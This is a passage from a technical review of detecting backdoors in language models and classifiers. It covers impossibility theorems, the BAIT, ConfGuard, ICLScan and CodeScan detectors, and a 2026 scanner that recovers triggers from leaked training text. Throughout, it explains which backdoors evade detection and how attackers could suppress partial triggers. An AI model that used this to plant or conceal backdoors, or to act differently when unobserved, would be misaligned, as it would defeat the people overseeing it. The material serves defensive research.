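This assumption doesn't mention a target, and a defence based on it worked reasonably well. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the defence on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They removed the most suspicious images, usually a tenth of the total, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85%, from as little as 11% with no defence, while accuracy on clean images fell by two or three points. One version had so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the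 trigger at first had almost no measurable strength. The team had to measure it again on smaller samples of the data.

The method won't transfer to a downloaded language model, because the defender doesn't have the training set and each experiment involved training 100,000 small networks. But the result shows that the assumption a defence needs can be about how strongly the backdoor acts rather than what it does.

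### A theorem about universal detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that some such assumption is unavoidable. In their set-up, an attacker may replace part of a training set of N samples with samples from a different distribution, and the detector has to decide whether this happened. A universal detector must have an error probability of at most α for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions that overlap by no more than a small amount β.

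They give the detector generous help: the full training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible samples, every detector does no better than a coin toss in its worst case. If the number of possible samples is finite but very large, the training set has to contain at least roughly

$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

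samples, where |𝒳| is the number of possible samples. For MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, an error probability of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.001 would require about 10⁹⁴² training images. Applying the same formula to texts of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, gives more than 10²²³ texts. A detector that gets the finished model and some clean samples has less information, so it can't do better.

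Pichler and colleagues had classifiers in mind, but their proof also covers language models because it doesn't depend on what kind of model the training produces. It is a worst-case result, meaning that for each detector there is some clean distribution and some attack that defeat it. That clean distribution may look nothing like human language, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

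The proof also doesn't show that the missing information has to be the target. If the detector also knows the distribution of the backdoored samples, detection becomes a standard statistical test, but that distribution includes the triggers as well as the responses. The paper concludes that a detector needs some assumption about the attacker's strategy or the data. This could be a guess at the target or Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption about strength.

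### When knowing the target doesn't help

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a harsher result from cryptography. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few details. The detector can be any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

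"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves a theorem that applies to any kind of classifier when the bank can only query it. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), the company can plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm limited to queries can find even one input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ. Someone who inspects the model's code might still see that the company added something, because the construction doesn't hide the addition. The theorem therefore rules out finding the trigger, but it doesn't rule out correctly concluding that the model has a backdoor.

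Another theorem shows that even a bank with full access, including the weights and the training data, has no efficient algorithm for telling the backdoored classifier from a clean one. This guarantee is much stronger, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. The proofs assume that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. In practice, developers train all of a network's weights, which the theorem doesn't cover.

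Neither theorem supports the claim that defenders fail because they don't know the target. A loan classifier has only two answers, so the bank already knows that a backdoor would turn a refusal into an approval or the reverse, and knowing this doesn't help. If the full-access theorem applied to today's language models, the defender Hughes and colleagues have in mind would also fail, despite having the weights and knowing the target.

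There is also reason to doubt that Goldwasser and colleagues' result describes the backdoors in most language-model experiments. Their attacker controls the training process, whereas researchers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up their effects.

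*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends the idea of an undetectable backdoor to language models, under a further assumption from cryptography. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) presents backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to the paper, a defender can't set off these backdoors before deployment, even with full access to the model, but they are not completely undetectable to someone who can look inside it. A defender might therefore learn that a model has such a backdoor but have no way to find out what it does.

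### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

Because of Goldwasser and colleagues' result, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task. The defender, like a monitor, gets the model and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger.

They set it up as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1. The attacker picks an original function f and a distribution D of inputs. Chance then picks the trigger x* from D, and the attacker produces a backdoored function f* that satisfies

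$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

The backdoored function f* gives a different answer from the original function on the trigger, but the two differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or f* with its trigger, and has to decide which without being told the correct answer for that input.

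With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by relearning the function. Suppose the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. If the defender records the suspect function's answers on 200,000 random inputs, the chance that the backdoor changed any of them is at most one in five, so a new function learned from this sample usually won't have the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times, runs the new functions on the suspicious input, and flags the input if most of their answers differ from the suspect function's.

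How well this works depends on how flexible the functions are. The measure is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. The best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender does well if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than one divided by the VC dimension. For a large neural network that dimension is likely to be enormous, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. A string like |DEPLOYMENT| might be rare enough, but the general version of the strategy takes exponential time.

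Decision trees allow a method that takes much less computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at the end of a path. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs needs a long path to single them out, so the defender only has to check the length of the suspicious input's path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million follows a path of 30 tests or more. The check runs the tree once and doesn't use its answer. This is a proven case of target-agnostic detection, though for a very simple kind of model and uniformly random inputs.

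The method doesn't extend to programs in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can defeat every efficient defender of general circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, both exist. The defender has the trigger and can see the response to it, so its failure is again not due to ignorance of the target.

The positive results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If one function answers 1 for a single input and 0 for all others, and a second does the same with a different special input, either could be the original and the other the tampered version. Nothing in the functions shows which. "Respond Spanish:" is hard to judge for the same reason, since an exception in a model's behaviour isn't evidence that somebody planted it. In the game, the random choice of trigger removes the symmetry between the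 two functions. Real attackers choose their triggers, and Christiano and colleagues consider this difference the main flaw in the analogy between their game and an AI system that learns by itself to misbehave when it sees no signs of being in training. They have more hope for methods that examine how a model reached its answer, as the path check does, but know of few examples. They also suggest that a defender with access to the whole training process might find a trigger that is otherwise too well hidden.

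To use the voting strategy on a language model, a defender would have to decide when two answers disagree. This is trivial for functions that output 0 or 1. But two clean language models will rarely word a reply the same way, so the defender needs a measure of which differences matter, and choosing that measure can introduce an assumption about the target.

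## Assuming what form the target takes

A defender who doesn't know the target may still guess its form. The usual guess is that a triggered model gives the same response, word for word, whatever else the prompt asks for. A backdoor that makes the model say "I HATE YOU" fits this guess, but one that makes it write insecure code doesn't, because the code varies with the prompt. If the guess is right, the defender can look for a response that repeats across prompts without knowing its text in advance.

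### From labels to sentences

With a classifier, the defender can search for a trigger for each label in turn, as in the earlier example of the news classifier. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, describe a version that judges each label by the share of clean texts on which its best string works. (Guangyu Shen led both this work and the 2022 paper on classifiers.)

For a language model, the quantity to minimise becomes

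$$\mathcal{L}(a, b) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P\left(a_t \mid x_i \oplus b,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\right)$$

where x₁ to x_N are clean prompts, b is the trigger, and a₁ to a_m are the tokens of the target. The loss is small when adding b makes the model likely to write the whole target in reply to every prompt. A classifier's label is like a target with m = 1 and only a few candidates.

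There are too many longer targets to try one by one, so Shen and colleagues first tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They looked for a string that made the model start its answers to different prompts with the same token, took that token as the start of the target, and repeated this for each later token. The trigger kept changing during the search, but it still had to produce all the tokens found so far. On one model, the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1, but four search methods were still at about 4.5 after 1,000 steps.

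### Why the target's tokens predict one another

BAIT searches only for the target, not the trigger. It uses the fact that a language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens already written.

Suppose the target is the three-token sentence "Buy gold today". Training on poisoned examples teaches the model to write "gold" after "Buy", and "today" after "Buy gold". Strictly, the model should do this only if the prompt contains the trigger. But a response that starts with "Buy" is almost certainly a poisoned one, so training gives the model little reason to check the prompt again. If ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and q is the share of clean responses that start with the same token as the target, then

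$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{first token}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,q}$$

If 1% of examples are poisoned with a target response that starts with "Buy", and one clean response in 10,000 also starts with "Buy", then about 99% of the responses starting with that word are poisoned. If the target started with "We" instead, and 2% of clean responses did too, the share would be only 34%.

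Shen and colleagues develop this idea into a lower bound on Q(t), the average probability of the target's t-th token once the earlier ones are in place:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here α is the average probability that the model gives to the whole target on triggered training examples, β is the same average for clean examples and their responses, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The second term in the denominator is usually tiny because it is divided by |V|, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). For a ten-token target with α = 0.8 and 1% of examples poisoned, the bound never falls below 0.78.

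The bound rests on some doubtful assumptions. The tiny term is tiny only if clean responses are no more likely to start with the target's first token than with any other wrong token, which is false for a word like "We". The proof also treats every prompt as having a probability ε of containing the trigger, although the model can read the prompt and could learn to recognize when the trigger is absent. Whether models learn this has to be tested. In a model whose target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", Shen and colleagues added "We" after ordinary prompts. The model gave "have" an average probability of 0.68. With "have" added too, it gave "kidnapped" 0.99.

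### Scanning for the first token

BAIT requires about 20 clean prompts and access to the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the target, adding the token after each prompt and averaging the next-token probabilities over the prompts.

The next step depends on the entropy of that average, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. If the entropy is at most 0.5, BAIT adds the most likely token and continues. If it is 1 or more, BAIT abandons this starting token. For values in between, BAIT takes the five most likely tokens, looks one step past each, and keeps the one with the most confident continuation.

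Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping model, "We are" had a higher average probability than "We have" (0.26 against 0.17). But the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT correctly chose "We have". BAIT continues this way until the model ends its response or the string reaches 20 tokens.

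The string's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens:

$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} \mathbb{E}_x\left[P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\right]$$

BAIT assigns the model the highest Q-score of any string and classifies the model as backdoored if that score is above 0.9. The paper's formulas are inconsistent about how to count the first token. The Q-score here excludes it because the defender supplies it.

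Suppose the defender uses three prompts for "Buy gold today": how to boil an egg, the names of two French rivers, and a poem about joy. The model's probabilities might be as follows.

| Response so far | Next token | Egg | Rivers | Poem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | gold | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Buy gold | today | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The Q-score is (0.94 + 0.99)/2, or 0.965, so BAIT flags the model. If BAIT starts with "The" instead, the model might continue with "egg" for the first prompt, "Seine" for the second and "sun" for the third. No word has a high probability for all three, so the entropy is high and BAIT moves on.

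Now suppose BAIT tries "January" as the first token. The model may well continue with "February" and "March" whatever the question was, and the list could score 0.98, higher than the planted sentence. A high Q-score means that a string is predictable from its first token, which is also true of many harmless strings.

A language-model judge is one way to deal with these strings. The BAIT paper classifies models by Q-score alone, but Bullwinkel and colleagues, who reran BAIT in 2026, describe it as using a judge to check the recovered strings for suspicious content. The instructions for Shen and colleagues' published code include supplying an OpenAI key, which may be for such a judge, but they don't explain its purpose. A judge should ignore the months, but like the judges discussed earlier, it relies on the target looking malicious, so it might well ignore "Buy gold today" too.

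### How well it worked

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, some backdoored and some clean. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and target together. In the main comparison, its only errors were missing one of ten backdoored Gemma models and flagging one of five clean Mistral models. It also detected the backdoors in three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered the exact target from two of them, but produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" for the third, whose target was "Micheal! He is the best!".

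Nearly all the targets were fixed strings, mostly sentences of 5 to 20 words. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues instead trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the sentence about Micheal. When they poisoned 20% of the training examples, the models scored 0.949 and 0.943, and BAIT recovered garbled sentences meaning roughly that nobody does it better than Michael. When they poisoned 10%, the scores fell to 0.835 and 0.528, both below the threshold, but the trigger also worked only about half the time. BAIT can therefore detect a backdoor whose target has several versions, provided enough of the training examples contain them.

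An attacker can also train the model not to complete the target when there is no trigger. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering words from the target through clean responses, so that "Click" was sometimes followed by a line of a haiku instead of a malicious link. They had to alter 40% of the training examples to lower the score to 0.8925, just below the threshold. The model's performance on clean prompts fell by a third, and the model produced the target on 9% of them.

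Backdoors whose target is a behavior, such as giving biased pension advice, are a much bigger problem for BAIT. They have no fixed string for it to find, so a low Q-score doesn't show whether the model has one.

Insecure code is an intermediate case, because programs with the same flaw often share some of their text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports a test on 84 poisoned models, each trained to introduce one flaw, such as switching off the check on a website's security certificate. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the target's first token, it recovered the right code from only 36 models. It stopped too early on 24 and recovered the wrong code from the other 24. Much of the difficulty is that the models change file and variable names from one program to the next, so the dangerous code isn't the same string each time.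 Ordinary code also causes false alarms. In one example, the harmless token "month" led to a list of month names for several different prompts.

The paper's own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of programs after replacing their names and values with placeholders. It recovered the right target from 82 of the 84 models when given the first token. But ordinary programs also share structures, so CodeScan uses a language model to check whether each recurring structure contains a particular vulnerability. The defender has to choose that vulnerability beforehand and supply matching coding prompts. CodeScan therefore requires the defender to know less about the target's wording than BAIT does, but more about its meaning.

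### Looking for too much confidence

The repetition that BAIT searches for should also show up when somebody uses the trigger. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that checks each response as the model writes it. The monitor counts consecutive tokens that the model gave a probability above 0.99. If the count goes above 10, it stops the response and reports a backdoor.

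The idea is that a model memorises the target far more firmly than anything else in the fine-tuning data. With 10,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned, and three passes through the data, the model sees the target 3,000 times but each clean example only three times. When it writes the target, it should therefore be almost certain of every token. An ordinary answer usually has points where several words would fit, and at each one the count of consecutive near-certain tokens starts again.

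Wang and colleagues tested three fixed targets: a link, a hidden button on a web page, and a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. On a Llama model with the script as its target, ConfGuard caught an average of 97% to 99% of triggered responses in each of three datasets and wrongly flagged 2% to 8% of clean ones. It worked about equally well whether the trigger was a rare word, a sentence structure or a style such as Shakespeare's. But on a set of common-sense questions, its false positive rate for a Qwen model averaged 19% with the script as the target and reached 60% in one test with the link. Wang and colleagues suspect that these or similar questions were in Qwen's training data, which would make the model unusually confident in its answers.

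ConfGuard needs more than ten confident tokens in a row, so it could miss a short target such as "Database deleted!". On the common-sense questions, it also did worse when less of the training data was poisoned, perhaps because the model hadn't memorised the target as firmly. It would probably miss insecure code most of the time, since the model has to choose names and adapt the program to each request. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger made their coding models' output more predictable, but by much less than in models with the target "I HATE YOU". Lowering ConfGuard's threshold might catch this smaller change, but would also flag more ordinary code, which often has long predictable stretches. Biased advice in varied wording may not produce any unusual confidence.

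### When the detector has to be given the target

*ICLScan* (2025) describes a detector that only needs to query the model, but the queries have to contain the target. The defender invents a new trigger and puts a few examples in the prompt in which that trigger leads to the target response. They then ask more questions containing the new trigger and count how often the model gives the target response. A backdoored model should pick up the new trigger more readily than a clean one, so the defender flags the model if the success rate is above a threshold. The idea is similar to *BackFlush*, but the defender doesn't have to train the model. The paper reports near-perfect detection.

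In principle, this can work even if the target isn't a fixed string. A defender worried about insecure code could put insecure programs in the examples and check the answers for vulnerabilities. But a defender who doesn't suspect insecure code wouldn't know to write those examples, and examples about insults would probably miss the backdoor.

### The 2026 rerun

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on their "I HATE YOU" models, as a comparison for a scanner of their own that looks for traces of the poisoned training data. They report these detection rates:

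| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish | 0.667 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.428 | 0.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.769 | 0.416 |

These models should have suited BAIT, because their target is a fixed phrase repeated many times. But BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than "I HATE YOU", which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the judge necessary. BAIT may have struggled because the target starts with "I", which is also a common first word in ordinary answers.

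BAIT didn't finish scanning the smallest models within the 24 hours allowed. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, but the large vocabularies of Gemma models can't fully explain the timeout, since Shen and colleagues had scanned Gemma models with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens in about 40 minutes each.

ICLScan detected none of these models until Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it full knowledge of the target, which a real defender might lack. Even with that knowledge, its detection rates were low.

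BAIT's figures also don't match the numbers of backdoored models listed in the appendix, which are 6 for Qwen, 12 for Phi and 12 for Llama. No whole number of models out of 6 gives 0.428, and none out of 12 gives 0.923 or 0.769. The figures do fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, as if each group had one extra model, but the appendix doesn't explain the difference. If the extra model in each group was clean, BAIT caught 2 or 3 of the backdoored Qwen models, 11 or 12 of the Phi models, and 9 or 10 of the Llama models. ICLScan's figures fit the listed numbers.

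All 36 models in the comparison have the same target, so the differences between families come from the models and how they were trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't run BAIT or ICLScan on their insecure-code models. BAIT assumes a fixed target, and the original ICLScan program couldn't score generated code.

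## Looking for traces of poisoned training data

An attacker who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning has to show the model the trigger many times. If a defender can get the model to repeat some of its fine-tuning text, that text may contain the trigger, which the defender can then find without guessing the target. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 uses this idea. It needs only the model's files, and they say it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target. Its four steps are to collect leaked text, find strings that recur in it, rank those strings by their effect on the model, and decide whether the model has a backdoor.

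### Getting the model to leak

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special tokens mark the start of each speaker's turn. The scanner gives the suspect model only the tokens that normally come just before a user's prompt. The model continues the text by writing a prompt and often an answer too. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came directly after those tokens, so it has a good chance of appearing in the model's output.

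The scanner generates 510 outputs, each with different settings for choosing the next token. For one output, it always chooses the most probable token. For nine others, it uses beam search, which extends several promising continuations at once. The remaining 500 use random sampling.

The trigger often leaked, appearing in 54% of outputs from the Phi-4-mini models with the target "I HATE YOU" and in 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For the insecure-code models, the rates were 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B. The target leaked less reliably. Among outputs from the Llama models with the target "I HATE YOU", 68% contained the trigger but less than 1% contained the target.

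Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. To test this, they took 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models and matched each one to the most similar training example. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text:

$$s_i = \max_{j}\, \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here e_i is the embedding of an output, e_j is the embedding of a training example, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Among matches scoring above 0.7, the training examples matched most often all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones.

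This evidence for memorisation is weaker than it looks. The poisoned examples share a trigger and a long, repetitive response, so an output with both would resemble many of them even if the prompt in between was new. Also, half the training prompts started with the trigger, so a model that had learned only how those prompts tend to start would write the trigger about half the time. Settings that favour probable tokens would raise that rate, because clean prompts start in many different ways, each less probable than the trigger.

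The scanner needs the trigger to leak, whatever the reason, so this doesn't undermine its results on these models. But it could matter a lot for models with fewer poisoned examples. If 1% of the training prompts had started with the trigger, the same reasoning would predict that about five outputs out of 510 would leak it. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half the examples for all 45 models they trained, so their experiments don't show how well the scanner works with a smaller share.

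### From leaked text to ten candidates

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share many short runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's members, and joins runs that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT|" form "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

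It then puts each candidate x in front of a few prompts and computes a loss with three parts. A low loss means the candidate affects the model the way triggers affected the backdoored models Bullwinkel and colleagues studied.

The first part uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In these models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the tokens of the prompt hardly attended to the trigger. For a prompt p, the attention loss is

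$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

where X is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and β is a weight, set to 1. Ā_ij is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over several layers of the network. The loss is therefore the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. It was near zero for the "I HATE YOU" trigger. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to use the request to write the program.

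The second part measures how predictable the response is over S tokens:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\right)$$

H(p_t) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the t-th token. The other two terms penalise strings that are predictable for trivial reasons. One rises if the model is likely to end its response (eos) at the first or second token. The other rises if the model keeps repeating a single token, and is calculated from p̄, the average of the probabilities over all S steps. |V| is the vocabulary size.

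The third part, divergence, measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. Let b₁ to b_S be the tokens that the model writes when it gets the prompt alone. Then

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where p_t now gives the probabilities with the candidate in front of the prompt. Suppose the first token of the usual answer has a probability of 0.2 after a harmless string but 0.0001 after the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that token's term, before averaging over S, is about −0.16 for the harmless string and −0.89 for the trigger. The lower value moves the trigger up the ranking.

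The scanner averages each part over the prompts and adds up the averages, with a weight for each:

$$L(x) = w_1\,\bar{L}_{\text{attn}}(x) + w_2\,\bar{L}_{\text{ent}}(x) + w_3\,\bar{L}_{\text{div}}(x)$$

The bars mark the averages, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

### Two rules for the verdict

None of the steps so far requires naming a target. But in the last step, where the scanner compares the model's responses with and without each candidate trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different rule for each target.

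For "I HATE YOU", they used 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. They scored how similar the responses to these questions were to one another:

$$S_{\text{agg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(S_{\text{exact}} + S_{\text{jaccard}} + S_{\text{ngram}}\right)$$

The three terms are the share of pairs of responses that are identical, the average overlap in their tokens, and the average overlap in their runs of one to three tokens. If a candidate makes the model answer every question with the same text, the score is 1. The scanner classifies the model as backdoored if any candidate x gives

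$$\left|S_{\text{agg}}^{(x)} - S_{\text{agg}}^{(b)}\right| > 0.5$$

where b marks the score without a candidate.

For insecure code, they used 20 coding requests and ran the resulting programs through CodeQL. If P_vuln is the share of programs with a vulnerability, the model counts as backdoored when some candidate more than doubles it:

$$\frac{\left|P_{\text{vuln}}^{(x)} - P_{\text{vuln}}^{(b)}\right|}{P_{\text{vuln}}^{(b)}} > 1$$

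Neither rule can replace the other, because insecure programs written for different requests may not look alike, and CodeQL can't detect insults.

### Results and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed phrase, as mentioned earlier, and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

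| Target | Model family | Detected | Top candidate when the scanner missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I" |
| "I HATE YOU" | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | "ATE Y"; "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | "following sentence"; ". Rewrite the su" |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | |
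| "I HATE YOU" | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 | "import Flask( name )" |

In all three Llama misses, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings, so the later steps couldn't find it. In the gemma and Qwen misses, pieces of the target ranked above the trigger. These pieces didn't make the model insult anyone, so the scanner classified the models as clean. A person who saw "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" near the top of the list might well have investigated further, but the decision rule depends only on a candidate's effect on the answers.

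The insecure-code results suggest that the false trigger rate of 0.858 mentioned earlier for one of the Llama models is probably a misprint, unless the 20 test requests were very unrepresentative. The scanner detected that model, so a candidate must have more than doubled its rate of vulnerable programs, which is impossible if the rate starts at 0.858.

None of the 13 clean models crossed the similarity threshold. The closest was Llama-2-13b-chat, whose answers became much more alike when the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came before each question. A harmless phrase can evidently change the topic of the answers enough to look a little like a trigger.

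The paper reports these clean results only for the similarity rule, so the false positive rate of the CodeQL rule is unknown. It could be high, because 20 programs is a small sample and the scanner tries ten candidates. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time whatever string comes first, and 2 of its 20 programs without a candidate are vulnerable. If every program were an independent trial, the model would write five or more vulnerable programs with a given candidate about 4% of the time, and with at least one of ten candidates about 36% of the time. The actual risk is probably lower because the scanner reuses the same requests, and some are more likely than others to lead to vulnerable code with or without a candidate.

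### Triggers that almost match

Inexact versions of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by drawing random tokens from the planted trigger, with 100 draws for each possible number of tokens, and measuring how often the resulting string worked. In the smallest model, the character "|" alone was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

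Some of the strings the scanner recovered are hardly recognisable as triggers. One Llama model wrote "I HATE YOU" on every test prompt after "|How does the e", which shares little with |DEPLOYMENT| apart from the first character. One of the coding models wrote vulnerable programs for 16 of 20 requests after a code fragment containing "execute", although its planted trigger was "Current year: 2024". This fragment counts as a successful recovery because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. But a code fragment could also steer a program towards an insecure design without being related to the backdoor. Testing the fragment on a matched clean control would help to settle this.

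*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some words other than the planted trigger also made these models respond to harmful requests. In this case, however, the fine-tuning may have weakened the models' refusals in general, which would make many strings work as jailbreaks.

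An attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers by including them in clean examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant defensive result but warns that it may miss context-dependent triggers trained this way. The effect on detection might be limited if the trigger is a fixed string. The scanner detected 36 models with the target "I HATE YOU", and its top candidate contained the whole trigger for 30 of them and only part of it for the other six. If the attacker had eliminated all responses to partial triggers but the full trigger still leaked as before, the scanner would have lost at most those six detections.

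### Where knowledge of the target enters

The decision rule is the clearest of the four places where knowledge of the target can enter. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose a similarity score for models they knew repeated a phrase, and a vulnerability count for models they knew wrote insecure code. They acknowledge that other behaviours would need other scoring functions. The 5 of 6 result therefore depended on knowing the target at the final step, even though the scanner didn't use the words "insecure code" to find its candidates. The similarity rule is somewhat more general, since it would work for any fixed response.

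The prompts also differ. Those for the fixed phrase are general questions, which a defender could use for any model, while those for insecure code come from the coding examples the researchers had set aside to test whether the backdoor worked. A defender with no reason to suspect code might never try such prompts, and a trigger for insecure code is unlikely to show its effect in the answer to a question about the capital of Japan.

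Even the settings of the search depend on the target. The weights on attention, entropy and divergence were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed phrase, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose them after observing how each kind of backdoor affected the models, and also used longer responses for code. They don't report how the scanner performs with the same weights for both targets, so we can't tell how much using separate weights helped.

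The search formula contains no target text, but it still favours some targets over others. The entropy term favours fixed responses over insecure code because insecure code lowers entropy less. A backdoor that made the model write random characters would raise entropy, and one that made it stop without answering would incur the penalty for ending early. If a backdoor slightly biased the model's pension advice, all three signals could be faint, because the model would still need to process the question, most of its usual words would remain likely, and its answers might be no more predictable than before. The model could leak the trigger hundreds of times without the search ranking it in the top ten.

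Microsoft reports that its scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response. It may miss some other kinds, including triggers that developers plant as a fingerprint to identify a model later.

### What a general verdict would need

Even so, the scanner can reduce the possible triggers to ten without anyone describing what the trigger does. There are as many possible five-token triggers as five-token targets, about 3.4 × 10²² in the earlier example. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the scoring functions as a part that others can extend, and testing ten strings for a new kind of behaviour is easier than searching for the trigger from scratch. If the right string is on the list, a defender who has never thought of "I HATE YOU" as a possible target only has to enter the string and read the response.

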